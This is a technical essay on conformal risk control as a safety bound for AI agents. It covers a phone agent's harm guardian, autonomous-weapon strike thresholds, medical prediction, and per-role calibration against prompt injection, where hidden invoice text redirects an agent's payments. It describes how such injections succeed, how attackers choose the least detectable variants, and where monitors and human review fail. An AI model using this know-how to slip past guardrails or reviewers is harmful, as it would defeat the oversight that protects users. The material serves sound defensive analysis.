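CORA did more harm per step than the agent without it, but it also executed far more steps, and a smaller share of the steps it executed were harmful. Its clear success was in intervention F1, a score for choosing the right response to a harmful step. The right response is to stop when the owner's request is wrong, to ask the owner about suspicious text on the screen, and to reconsider after a mistake.

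The paper calls the share of steps executed the "Goal Achievement Rate", but its formula does not measure whether the agent achieved any goal. The harmful share of executed steps looks unreliable. It can't be lower than the harmful share of all steps, since it divides the same count by a smaller number. Yet for another agent, based on GPT-5 mini, the paper reports 0.34% of executed steps and 0.40% of all steps as harmful.

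When the team added the harmless tasks and gave both halves equal weight, CORA's harm rate dropped to 2.19%. This halved the rate without making the agent safer, because the harmless half contained no harmful steps. On MobileRisk, a separate public benchmark, CORA caught 76.47% of unsafe cases, compared with 44.12% for AutoGLM, but it also raised false alarms on 53.92% of safe cases, compared with 26.47% for AutoGLM. CORA succeeded in eight of 20 everyday tasks and AutoGLM in six, but 20 tasks are too few to show much.

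None of these results directly tests the theorem, because the team deliberately kept the Phone-Harm tasks separate from the calibration data. A closer test used a pool of 1,075 actions and a 5% budget. The calibrated threshold let 89.95% of the actions run. Harmful actions that ran made up 2.42% of the pool (26 actions), well within the budget.

In another comparison, with the same threshold and a pool of the same size, the figure was 5.67%, which is over the budget. This comparison tested versions of the third model, which reviews referred actions, and 93.30% of the actions ran. Most likely, some referred actions ran after the review. If the two pools were the same, 36 more actions ran than in the earlier comparison, and 35 of them were harmful. The theorem covers only the Guardian's threshold, so when a later component can release actions the threshold held back, the designers have to include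 those releases in the loss to keep the guarantee.

### Harm among the actions that run

Because the bound covers all proposals, including those the agent refers, the harm rate among executed actions can exceed the bound. For example, if the agent executes half of its proposals, a 1% bound allows up to 2% of the executed actions to be harmful.

The bound can hold even when the Guardian cannot tell harmful proposals from harmless ones. Suppose 6% of proposals are harmful and the Guardian scores proposals at random. With a 2% budget and a large calibration set, the method will let roughly a third of the proposals run. About 2% of all proposals will then be both harmful and executed, which meets the bound. But 6% of the executed actions will be harmful, the same share as without the Guardian, so the owner gets less harm only because the agent does less.

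An owner might prefer a bound on the harmful share of executed actions, but the original theorem does not provide one because that share is not monotone, meaning it can rise or fall as the threshold rises. If one of ten executed actions is harmful, the share is 10%. Raising the threshold to admit ten more harmless actions lowers the share to 5%, and admitting another harmful action then raises it again. For non-monotone losses, the average loss under the basic rule can exceed the bound by almost any amount.

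Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a replacement for this case. If a model answers only when it is confident enough, its error rate among the answers it gives is at most

α + 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1)

K measures how many places the threshold can move in the ranked list of cases when one case is removed. With 1,075 cases, a 5% target and an average K of 5, the bound is about 5.9%. A good ranking keeps K small. But users must normally estimate K by resampling their own data, so their bound is partly an estimate, whereas the original method's bound is proven.

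### The luck of the calibration draw

The expected loss in the theorem is an average over both the next action and all the calibration sets that the engineers might have drawn. A company usually draws one set, fixes the threshold and sells the product. If that set happened to contain unusually few harmful actions with low scores, the threshold will be too permissive for every customer.

In *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) used conformal prediction to label images of colon tissue, aiming for answer sets that contain the right label 90% of the time. The method met this target on average over many calibration sets, as the theory predicts. But when calibration sets had only ten images each, 19% of them led to answer sets that contained the right label less than 85% of the time. With 200 images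 per calibration set, such large shortfalls disappeared.

Suppose each loss is either 0 or 1, and the rule allows k harmful executed actions among n calibration cases. The chance that the resulting threshold has a true harm rate above r is at most the probability of k or fewer harmful actions in n independent tries, each harmful with probability r. For Kladny and colleagues' smallest sets, this gives 0.85^10, or about 20%, which agrees well with their experiment.

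With 1,075 calibration cases and a 5% budget, the same calculation gives up to a 44% chance that the threshold's true harm rate is above 5%. Most overshoots are small, and the chance of a rate above 6% is about 6%. A buyer who wants to be 95% sure that this particular threshold's rate is at most 5% can ask for a stricter rule, which allows 41 harmful actions in calibration instead of 52.

Under such a guarantee, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the engineers have drawn a calibration set for which the harm rate is at most α. In the example, δ is 5%. Learn then Test provides guarantees of this kind for more general losses. As *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains, Learn then Test treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, and accepts a threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis, with a correction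 for testing many at once. It also works with several settings to tune. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses ordinary conformal risk control to limit invented statements, which depend on one setting, and Learn then Test to limit omissions, which depend on two.

The stronger guarantee also needs a stronger assumption. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain in their textbook that the cases must be independent draws from the same distribution, not just exchangeable. Otherwise a large calibration set need not resemble the cases to come. For a weapon or a payment agent calibrated once and then used thousands of times, the stronger guarantee is more relevant because it describes the threshold actually in use, though it is still a statement about a rate.

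### Who decides what counts as harm

Every number so far depends on someone labelling actions as harmful or harmless. For Phone-Harm, Feng and colleagues used human annotators, with a written manual and a procedure for settling disagreements. An action counts as harmful if it would violate the owner's goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome. The annotators saw only the information available at the step they were labelling. This suits a duty of conduct, under which a decision is also judged on the information available at the time.

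The team used a language model, Qwen-3, as an automated judge to score agents at scale. They report that it agreed well with the human labels, but give no figure. They told the judge to answer "no" when the evidence of harm is insufficient, to avoid blocking too much. That is a reasonable way to keep a phone convenient, but it probably makes the measured harm too low. If a calibration team's labels miss one in five harmful actions, regardless of the actions' scores, a 1% bound on labelled harm allows up to 1.25% actual harm.

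A mistaken bank transfer is fairly easy to recognise. Labelling a military strike as proportionate or not requires judging whether the expected civilian harm was "excessive", and people who know the law well disagree about that. De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020), in *Unreliable Protection*, tested how legal and moral experts from 11 countries, military officers from two, and laypeople make such decisions. The experts and officers responded well to the relevant factors, but the laypeople did not. However, the experts did not reasonably converge on how many civilian deaths are acceptable, according to *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the experiment's philosophical implications. The article argues that their wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can give practical guidance.

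Suppose two lawyers separately label 999 past strike proposals for a system with a 1% budget, which allows at most nine excessive strikes in calibration. At a given threshold, one lawyer finds nine excessive strikes among those the system would have carried out, so the threshold is allowed. The other finds 40, which gives a corrected average of 4.1% and rules the threshold out. The theorem holds for either set of labels, but it doesn't establish which lawyer is right. A majority vote among more lawyers would produce a single set of labels, and the guarantee would then limit how often the system carries out strikes that the majority considers excessive.

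Designers could avoid the word "excessive" by counting civilian deaths. The method allows this if the loss has a known maximum, B, which replaces the extra 1 in the formula. If a strike could kill at most 40 civilians and the limit is an average of 0.1 deaths per proposed strike, they need at least 399 labelled cases. But a count of deaths leaves out the military advantage, so the system would treat killing two civilians to destroy a missile launcher the same as killing two to destroy an empty truck.

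Counting deaths also requires knowing how many people each strike killed or would have killed. A phone company can run harmful taps in a sandbox with mock personal data to see what they do, but nobody can carry out the strikes that a cautious system would have referred just to find out who would have died. Those death counts have to come from simulations or expert estimates. For strikes that took place, the attacker, local hospitals and outside investigators may report different numbers.

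## Why a bound on the average says little about the decision at hand

Even if everyone agrees on what counts as harm and the labels contain no mistakes, a 1% bound on the average rate of harm allows a much higher rate in some situations, as long as the rate is lower in others.

Take an autonomous weapon that makes 95% of its decisions in open country, where 0.2% of them are harmful, and 5% in towns, where 16.2% are. Its average harm rate is

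0.95 × 0.2% + 0.05 × 16.2% = 0.19% + 0.81% = 1.0%

The weapon exactly meets a 1% limit on its average rate of harmful decisions. Of 10,000 decisions, 9,500 are in open country, where 19 are expected to be harmful, and 500 are in towns, where 81 are expected to be harmful. The expected rate in towns is therefore 16.2%. A commander about to use the weapon in a town needs to know that rate and cannot work it out from the average.

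### Average and conditional guarantees

Let L be the loss from the next decision, and let X be everything the system records about the situation before it acts, such as the location, the time and the sensor readings. Statisticians call these recorded facts features. The average guarantee, E[L] ≤ α, averages over all the situations that might come up. A conditional guarantee holds the situation fixed:

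E[L | X = x] ≤ α for every situation x

The vertical bar means "given that". A guarantee can also cover a group of situations, G, such as all decisions in towns:

E[L | X in G] ≤ α

If the bound holds in every exact situation, it also holds for every group and for the whole population, but the reverse is not true. The weapon above satisfies the average guarantee, yet its harm rate in towns is 16 times the budget.

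Even a guarantee for one exact situation x is about a probability, because x includes only what the system records. If the weapon's sensors can't detect people indoors, a strike beside an empty house and a strike beside a full one may have the same x, and the bound averages over both.

A bound of α on the average harm rate puts some limit on the rate in each group. If a group makes up a share π of all decisions, its harm rate can be at most α/π, since the harm within the group cannot exceed the total. With a 1% bound, the rate can reach 2% in a group with half of the decisions and 20% in a group with 5% of them. The limit is weakest for small groups, which may include the people most at risk. Suppose that 2% of the vehicles a weapon assesses are civilian, and that its only possible error is to strike one of them. A 1% bound then allows it to strike up to half of the civilian vehicles.

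### Uneven protection in two medical studies

*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) reports such differences in practice. The researchers trained five neural networks to distinguish seven skin conditions and used conformal prediction to turn each network's output into a set of possible diagnoses. They calibrated on 500 images at a time and averaged over ten random draws per network. Overall, the sets contained the right diagnosis as often as guaranteed, but this was because above-target results for ordinary moles, which are common and harmless, offset below-target results for each of the other six conditions, including melanoma, a dangerous cancer.

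Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, measured the gaps for patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. They used data from one visit to forecast markers of the disease, such as brain proteins and cognitive scores, one, two and four years later. Each forecast had a band meant to contain all the values measured at the later visit 90% or 95% of the time. The data came from two research cohorts, of 400 and 658 people. For every attribute except sex, the researchers named the highest-risk subgroup before looking at the results, so they could not pick whichever subgroup had done worst.

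In the subgroups with high genetic risk or more severe disease, the bands fell short of the target by an average of 6.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). In the subgroups based on sex, age, education and race, the average shortfall was zero, but it was about 5 points for people aged 80 or over and up to 9 points for people with at most 12 years of education.

Collecting more data of the same kind would not solve the problem. With a 90% target, the band covered 82.5% of the visits by patients with more severe dementia in one cohort. When the researchers enlarged the calibration set, coverage fell to 75%, and for patients who also carried a gene variant linked to the disease it was 64%. These percentages are imprecise because they come from a few dozen visits at most. Coverage was low because the band's single width was right for the population as a whole, while large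 forecasting errors were more common among these patients.

According to the paper's abstract, population-wide bands under-covered high-risk subgroups in 57 of 68 (84%) combinations of subgroup, forecasting model and target, but a later passage gives their failure rate as 44%. The higher figure probably includes failures of another standard method, which calibrates each subgroup separately.

### Why no useful method can protect every exact situation

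A user might respond by demanding a conditional guarantee. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) proved that no useful method can provide one if the features are continuous, like position or temperature, and the designers assume only that the cases are independent draws from the same source. With continuous features, exactly the same situation practically never occurs twice.

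Both papers are about the answer sets of conformal prediction. Suppose a method forecasts a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, and its interval must contain the true value with 95% probability in every exact situation. Then in almost every situation, the interval will be infinitely long at least 95% of the time. When the answer is a category, each category must appear in the set at least 95% of the time, however implausible. For seven skin conditions and a 90% target, Vovk's result means the average set would contain at least 6.3 of them.

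Missing the right answer can count as a loss of 1, which is why Angelopoulos and colleagues could treat these coverage guarantees as a special case of conformal risk control. The impossibility proof in Angelopoulos and colleagues' textbook also adapts easily to an agent that must either act or refer:

1. Choose an exact situation, x, in which acting is in fact harmless.
2. Imagine a second world that is the same as the real one, except that there is a tiny probability, ε, that exactly x comes up and acting does harm.
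3. A calibration set of n cases from the second world includes this harmful case with a probability of at most nε. With 1,075 cases and an ε of one in a billion, that is about one in a million. Otherwise, the data look just like data from the real world.
4. The guarantee must hold in the second world too, because the designers assumed nothing that rules it out. Acting at x is certain to do harm there, so the agent may act at x with a probability of at most α.
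5. Since the data are almost always the same in both worlds, the agent must be almost as cautious at x in the real one. As ε can be as small as we like, its probability of acting there is also at most α.

If a user insists on a 1% bound in every exact situation, the agent has at most a 1% chance of acting in any of them, however safe the action is. An agent that ignored its sensors and randomly referred 99% of its proposals would satisfy the same guarantee.

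Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the theorem also rules out a method that is this cautious only when the data are awkward and otherwise lets the agent proceed. If a method's guarantee holds for every possible distribution, the method is uninformative for every continuous one, including those in which risk changes gradually from one situation to the next.

Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, derive the result from the classical theory of statistical tests. Any method for producing answer sets amounts to testing, for each possible answer, whether the data completed with that answer fit the assumptions, and keeping the answers that the test does not reject. Coverage fails when the test rejects the true answer. The sets are small only if the test is good at rejecting wrong answers, which statisticians call power.

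A conditional guarantee limits false rejections in every case the assumptions allow. In one such case, the answer at x is picked at random from all the possible answers, while the calibration data look exactly as they do in reality. A theorem from 1955 limits a test's power to α plus a measure of the distance between two such cases, which is zero here. No method can therefore have more power than a random draw that rejects every answer with probability α and otherwise keeps them all.

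Designers can avoid the theorem's limit by changing its conditions. If the features take only a few values and each value recurs often, they can calibrate separately for each one. They can also make assumptions about the data. Tibshirani and colleagues note that in ordinary linear regression, the textbook prediction interval is valid in every exact situation if the relationship really is linear and the errors follow a normal distribution with constant spread. Lei and Wasserman designed a method that approaches conditional coverage as the data grow, if the probabilities vary smoothly.

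*ReCIRC* (2026) does something similar for risk control by first estimating how risk depends on the situation. Its average guarantee holds however bad these estimates are, but the risk in a given situation is close to α only if they are accurate. Assuming that risk varies smoothly is reasonable for blood pressure, since a patient aged 51 is much like one aged 50, but less so for a strike, where moving the aim point by ten metres can bring a school within range of the blast.

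### Protecting every group above a minimum size

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020) looked for a compromise. They imagine a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. To prevent this, they consider a guarantee for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. If δ is 10%, the forecasts would have to be right 95% of the time in any group containing at least a tenth of the patients.

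There is an easy way to achieve this, which is to run the ordinary method with an error level of αδ instead of α. For any group G with a share of at least δ,

αδ ≥ P(error) ≥ P(error and in G) = P(in G) × P(error | in G) ≥ δ × P(error | in G)

and dividing by δ shows that the error rate within the group is at most α. The price is high. To guarantee 95% accuracy in every group of at least 10%, the doctor needs intervals that are right 99.5% of the time overall, which are usually much wider.

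Barber and colleagues then proved that no method can do essentially better on average interval length. "Every group" includes groups that nobody would think to name. When features are continuous, a limited data set can't rule out that all the errors fall within one oddly shaped group containing exactly a share δ of the cases. If the overall error rate were e, the rate in that group would be e/δ. To keep that rate at or below α, e must be at most αδ, which is the level the easy method uses.

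For the weapon, guaranteeing a 1% limit in every group with at least 5% of the decisions means setting an overall limit of 0.05%, which raises the smallest usable calibration set from 99 cases to 1,999. The stricter threshold applies everywhere, so the weapon will refer many harmless proposals in open country to protect people in towns. In smaller groups, the harm rate may still exceed 1%; if 1% of the decisions concern targets near hospitals, up to 5% of those could be harmful. Designers can do better by naming a modest number of groups in advance and calibrating for each, but they then have to know which groups matter.

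### Mistaking the average for a personal figure

Calling average coverage "personalized", as some applied papers do, ignores such differences between groups. Hullman and colleagues write that this error happens "occasionally" and cite two examples, but they did not survey the literature, so it is unclear how common the error is.

Mehrtens and colleagues found a related mistake in several publications on medical images, which kept only the cases where conformal prediction left a single possible diagnosis, on the expectation that these would be more accurate. They often are, and in the skin test the single-diagnosis sets were right more often than the target because the neural network's own confidence was informative. But the guarantee covers all cases together and does not apply to this selection, just as a bound on all of an agent's proposals does not apply to the ones it executes.

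### Which group's rate applies

Replacing the population average with a patient's own rate runs into what philosophers call the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many groups, often with different rates, and the statistics alone do not determine which rate to use. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, discusses the actress Angelina Jolie, who learned that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The number presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who also classified her by other characteristics could have reached a different number, and each number could be correct for its group.

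The separate rates of two groups are not enough to determine the rate for decisions that belong to both. *Reconciling Heterogeneous Effects in Causal Inference* (2024) states this problem formally for two groups that overlap without either containing the other. Suppose that 2,000 of the weapon's 10,000 decisions happen at night and that 30 of these are harmful, a rate of 1.5%. A decision in a town at night then belongs to one group with a rate of 16.2% and another with a rate of 1.5%. Suppose also that 100 decisions are both in towns and at night. Only 19 harmful decisions happen in open country, so at least 11 of the 30 harmful decisions at night must be in towns, and all 30 might be. The rate for towns at night could therefore be anything from 11% to 30%.

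The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group "for which suitable statistics can be compiled", in a passage quoted in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*. This sensible advice does not help a commander who has figures for decisions in towns and for decisions at night, but not for decisions in towns at night, because neither group lies within the other. Narrower groups also contain fewer past cases, and the narrowest contains only the present decision, for which there is no measured rate. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that researchers can learn the average for a large enough group from data, but never an individual probability. They can reject a model whose predictions do not match the group averages, but two models may match them and still give different probabilities for the same person.

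Better calibration does not remove the problem either. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, an article on the fairness of risk scores, Hu (2024) argues that it is a fallacy to apply a group's rate to someone merely because she is a member. A model may be accurate on average for women and for smokers but not for another group the same person belongs to. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated in every group, because for any other predictor one can form a group from exactly the cases it gets wrong.

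Defenders of average guarantees can reply that human judgement has the same problem. Höltgen argues that every probability, including forecasts by people, who also work with limited information, depends on a choice of which facts about a situation to use and which to ignore. Hu cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability meant to guide belief. According to *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), Hájek thought that we can at most hope to establish that a correct reference class exists, and that finding out which one it is will always be difficult.

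This reply is strong, because the commander's one-in-ten estimate for hitting a car near the radar also came from a group: random moments on that road. If a group's rate could never inform a single decision, the commander's estimate would be worthless too, and nobody could forecast civilian harm as the law requires.

But the reply does not show that all groups are equally good. The commander's estimate uses the traffic on this road, while the guarantee averages over every proposal the weapon might make. Someone with a duty to consider the available information has a reason to prefer the narrower group, because using the wider one means ignoring facts they already know.

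Höltgen's account helps explain when a wide group is good enough. Calibrated predictions show how many events will happen but not which ones, so they are useful to someone who cares equally about each event and wants to know the total. That may describe a ministry comparing the expected harm from two weapons, but it doesn't describe an officer deciding whether to strike a particular truck.

One weakness of human judgement is that its accuracy has rarely been measured. An officer's sense that a street is empty may rest on a few remembered streets, whereas the weapon's 16.2% comes from counted cases. But the officer can respond to something that never occurred in the calibration set. If a bus full of passengers stops beside the radar, the officer can see that the 1% average is the wrong figure to use, even if there are no statistics on strikes in that situation.

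## Bringing the guarantee closer to the single decision

With the same threshold everywhere, the weapon met its 1% limit overall but did harm in 16.2% of its decisions in towns. The simplest way to protect people in towns is to give towns their own threshold. Designers sort the labelled past cases into groups that don't overlap and run the usual rule on each group separately. Statisticians call this Mondrian calibration.

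### Calibrating each group separately

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that if all the cases are exchangeable, those within each group are too. The expected loss in each group therefore stays within the limit set for that group. The limits can differ, so a defence ministry could accept an expected loss of 1% in open country but only 0.1% near hospitals.

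A study of heart disease gives an idea of the drawback. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used the answers of 442,067 people in a US health survey to predict who had ever had a heart attack. For most people, conformal prediction returned "yes", "no" or both answers, and "both" meant a clinician would have to decide. The researchers aimed to include the right answer for 90% of people. They first used one threshold for everyone, then separate thresholds by sex and age.

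| Measure | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer included, ages 18 to 39 | 99% | 90% |
| Right answer included, ages 60 and over | 82% | 90% |
| Left to a clinician, ages 60 and over | 58.6% | 71.2% |
| No answer at all, ages 18 to 39 | 0% | 9.5% |

With one threshold for everyone, the people at the highest risk had the weakest guarantee. Separate thresholds for each age group brought every group to 90%, but would have left clinicians to decide many more of the older people's cases. Hardly any of the younger people had had a heart attack, so "no" was almost always right for them, and the method could get down to its 90% target only by giving some of them no answer. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got better results by keeping the shared threshold for ages 18 to 39 and using separate ones for the other age groups.

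The 90% figure also includes the people whose cases went to a clinician. A set with both answers can't be wrong, so all the errors are among people who received a single answer. Under the shared threshold, 44% of the single answers for people aged 60 and over were wrong. Under the separate thresholds, 28.8% of older people receive a single answer and 10% of older people receive a wrong one, so about 35% of their single answers are still wrong. A doctor can therefore have a valid guarantee for a patient's age group even when the answer for that patient is rather unreliable.

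### How many groups the data can support

Each group needs its own calibration cases. A 1% budget requires at least 99 per group, the same minimum as for a whole population. If designers describe situations by yes-or-no features, such as town or country, and day or night, each added feature doubles the number of groups.

| Yes-or-no features | Groups | Smallest calibration set for a 1% budget in each |
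|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 198 |
| 3 | 8 | 792 |
| 5 | 32 | 3,168 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 101,376 |

These totals hold only if the cases are spread evenly over the groups, which they rarely are. If one decision in 1,000 takes place near a hospital at night, designers need about 99,000 cases to collect 99 of that kind.

A cleverer rule can't avoid this minimum if it uses only the group's own cases. Suppose a group has 50 past cases, all harmless, and a 1% budget. The designers must allow for the possibility that exactly one of 51 cases, these 50 and the next, does harm unless the agent refers it. Because the cases are exchangeable, the harmful one is equally likely to be any of the 51, so the chance that it is the next one is about 2%. If it is, the designers will have seen the same 50 harmless cases. A rule that lets the agent act on that evidence can therefore have an expected loss of about 2%, which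 is over the budget, so a valid rule must refer the next case. Aldirawi and Guo prove this for every deterministic rule, but they note that the result does not cover methods that borrow data from other groups.

Small groups can also leave part of their budget unused, because calibration can only let through a whole number of harmful cases. With 198 cases and a 1% budget, the rule lets none through, and the expected harm is at most 1/199, or about half the budget. With 199 cases, it can let one through and use the full 1%.

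Designers can use fewer groups if the groups overlap. They could calibrate one threshold on all decisions in towns and another on all decisions at night, then apply the stricter of the two to a decision in a town at night. Both groups keep their guarantees, since a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Aldirawi and Guo prove the equivalent result for answer sets and show that this approach can be more cautious than necessary. It also doesn't guarantee the 1% limit for decisions in towns at night, since all the harm permitted in towns could fall on those decisions.

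Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, try to protect unusual situations without naming groups. They take the error rate around each situation, averaged over similar ones, and bound the root mean square of these local rates. This means squaring the rates, averaging the squares and taking the square root, so high local rates count for more. Their method is for answer sets, but the same measure applied to the weapon's harm rates in open country and towns gives

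√(0.95 × 0.2%² + 0.05 × 16.2%²) ≈ 3.6%

The weapon would fail a 1% limit of this kind, although its plain average is exactly 1%. A group with 5% of the decisions could have a harm rate of at most about 4.5% under the new limit, compared with 20% under the old one. The new limit protects people in small groups better, but it still permits some local rates well above 1%.

### Calibrating the part of the action that can do harm

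Designers can also divide up the action itself, as Rahman and colleagues did when they calibrated each kind of field in a tool call separately. In their example, an agent reads an invoice in order to pay it, and hidden text redirects the payment to a new account. Outside text may properly influence the content of an email, but it should never determine who receives the money.

Each kind of field, such as target, credential, command or content, is called a role and has its own budget. A field counts as violated when outside text changes its value against the user's intent. The risk score compares the value's similarity to the outside text with its similarity to the user's request. If the score exceeds the role's threshold, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise abstains or asks a person.

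With a single budget for all fields, the violation rate can be low overall but high among the few dangerous fields. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the tests, so a 1% bound on all fields would allow violations in about 8% of targets. This happened on two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. On AgentDojo, with a 10% budget for all fields, attackers changed 10.5% of the target fields filled in by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Calibrating target fields separately reduced this to zero. On InjecAgent, with the same 10% budget, a shared threshold kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every target field that attackers had changed.

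Giving dangerous fields more weight in a single shared loss didn't solve the problem. Depending on the weights and the language model, these versions either exceeded a 1% budget for targets, with violation rates of up to 21.2%, or blocked so much that one agent completed only 0.4% of its tasks.

Rahman and colleagues had too few credential examples to calibrate credentials separately, so they pooled them with targets and commands. They observed no credential violations, but the guarantee covers only the pool as a whole, so the violation rate for credentials alone could exceed the budget. Guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% for credentials alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 300 examples, and there were about 91 across all six language models.

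A harder test used tools absent from the calibration data. AgentDojo has four suites of tasks: banking, office work, Slack messages and travel. The researchers calibrated on three suites and tested on the fourth. This gave 24 combinations of test suite and language model, each with a 2% budget for targets.

| Method | Combinations within budget | Worst violation rate | Harmless fields blocked or changed |
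|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold for each role | 24 of 24 | 1.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed threshold for each role | 19 of 24 | 3.8% | 33.0% |
| One fixed threshold | 14 of 24 | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| One calibrated threshold | 12 of 24 | 5.0% | 38.6% |

The method with the best compliance also interfered most with harmless fields. Its 24 successes were observed, but the theorem does not cover them because fields from an unfamiliar set of tools are not exchangeable with the calibration fields.

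In eight further tests, the researchers kept the old thresholds but changed the language model or the type of attack. The calibrated thresholds for each role stayed within the 2% budget every time. The fixed thresholds for each role did too, which suggests that the method's robustness came more from separating the roles than from the conformal correction. The correction did help once the researchers recalibrated on data from the new conditions. The calibrated thresholds then met the budget in 97.5% of tests, compared with 89.4% for fixed thresholds that were also reset.

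The researchers also simulated an attacker who picks the least detectable of several successful attacks, all from families absent from the calibration data. One fixed threshold allowed violations in 3.6% to 6.5% of targets, while thresholds calibrated for each role allowed none. The attacker could not alter the calibration data or use gradient-based search to improve the attack text.

In another test, the detector could not see the attacker's exact text. Because it relies on similar wording, it became almost useless. A single fixed threshold then allowed violations in 4.8% of targets on average and 60% at worst. The role-based method kept the average to 0.04%, but only after it was recalibrated on labelled examples of the new attack. It also blocked or changed 84% of harmless fields.

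Even in the ordinary tests, agents completed considerably fewer tasks with the method by role. They completed 35.1% of their tasks without any defence, 25.2% with the method if the system restored trusted values, and 9.9% if it refused instead. These figures are estimates from recorded runs, in which the agents could not try another route after a refusal.

The bound also depends on how often attacks occur. In the tests, between 85% and 94% of the target fields were attacked. If only 1% were attacked, a 1% bound on all target fields would hold even if every attack succeeded. Designers can avoid this by calibrating on attacked fields alone, which gives a bound on the share of attacks that succeed.

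A guarantee about recipients addresses a bank customer's fears more directly than one about all fields. But it still averages over everybody's payments, and it doesn't cover an agent that chooses the wrong tool, skips a necessary step or makes its calls in the wrong order.

### Bounding the worst losses

An average can be the same for many small harms as for one disaster. Suppose two weapons each have 100 equally likely outcomes. The first kills one civilian in each of ten outcomes, and the second kills ten civilians in one outcome. Both kill 0.1 civilians on average. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over only the worst outcomes. Over the worst 5%, the first weapon kills one civilian on average and the second kills two. Over the worst 1%, the figures are one and ten.

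Yeh, Christianson and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Risk Training*, extended conformal risk control to this measure. If the worst share of outcomes is 1 − δ, then

CVaR = the lowest value, over all t, of t + E[max(L − t, 0)] / (1 − δ)

Designers fix a value of t without looking at the calibration set, replace each loss L with t + max(L − t, 0)/(1 − δ), and choose the threshold with the usual rule. The new loss still never falls as the agent gets bolder, so the original proof applies to it. For any fixed t, the expected value of the new loss is at least as high as the true CVaR, so keeping it below a limit keeps the CVaR below that limit too.

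With t = 0, the new loss is L/(1 − δ), and a limit on the average of the worst 5% becomes a limit on the plain average that is 20 times as strict. For example, designers can keep the worst 5% of strikes to an average of two deaths by keeping the average over all strikes to 0.1. If a strike could kill at most 40 people, this requires 399 labelled cases, whereas a limit of two deaths on the plain average requires only 19. Another t may permit a less strict threshold but can't reduce the number of cases required. The extra data are hard to find because, as *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (2026) points out, the average over the worst cases depends on the events people observe least often.

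Tail control adds nothing when every loss is either 0 or 1, because CVaR is then the harm rate divided by 1 − δ, up to a maximum of 1. The user could get the same guarantee by setting a stricter limit on the harm rate. Tail control is useful when some harms are much larger than others, as when losses are measured in deaths or money.

Yeh and colleagues tested their method on a large battery, whose operator forecasts a day's electricity prices and then decides when to charge and when to sell. The average loss in the worst cases stayed within the limit at every setting they report. Training the forecasting model with the limit built in improved the operator's average result by 7.2% to 22.6%, compared with adding the limit after training.

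The proof requires a known maximum loss. The researchers based theirs on their training and validation data, in which no loss exceeded 100. Aldirawi and Guo warn that the largest loss in a calibration sample is not enough for such a proof, since the next case could be worse. A commander would have the same difficulty stating the most people a strike could kill. Even with a correct maximum, the limit would not show which strikes belong to the worst 5%, or whether the deaths in any of them were excessive for the military advantage.

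### Referring doubtful actions

Referral can change what happens in the single case, because somebody looks at the action before the agent carries it out. The harm it prevents depends on the share of harmful proposals that the system refers, s, and the share of those that reviewers catch, c. Out of H harmful proposals, the number that go ahead is

H × (1 − s × c)

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 300 are harmful. The system refers 2,000 proposals to reviewers, including 240 of the harmful ones, so s, the share of harmful proposals referred, is 0.8. The other 60 harmful proposals have low risk scores and run without review. If reviewers catch 90% of the harmful proposals they receive, they miss 24, so 84 go ahead in total. Even perfect reviewers would not stop the 60 they never see. An average guarantee is useful here because it bounds the share of proposals that are harmful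 and run without review, which is 0.6% in this example.

Lowering the threshold means that fewer harmful proposals run without review, but it takes more of the reviewers' time. Reviewing 2,000 referrals at five minutes each takes 167 hours. If the system refers 5,000 proposals instead, including 285 of the harmful ones, the same reviewers have only two minutes for each in those hours. If they catch only 60% of the harmful proposals at that speed, they miss 114. Another 15 run without review, so the total number of harmful proposals that go ahead rises from 84 to 129. Officers who must approve a long list of targets in a hurry face the same problem.

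Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them difficult to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews. After that, its reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the system refers everything |
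|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue that produces this pattern, so the numbers should not be applied to real reviewers. Still, the pattern shows that more referrals can make a system less safe if the reviewers' capacity stays the same.

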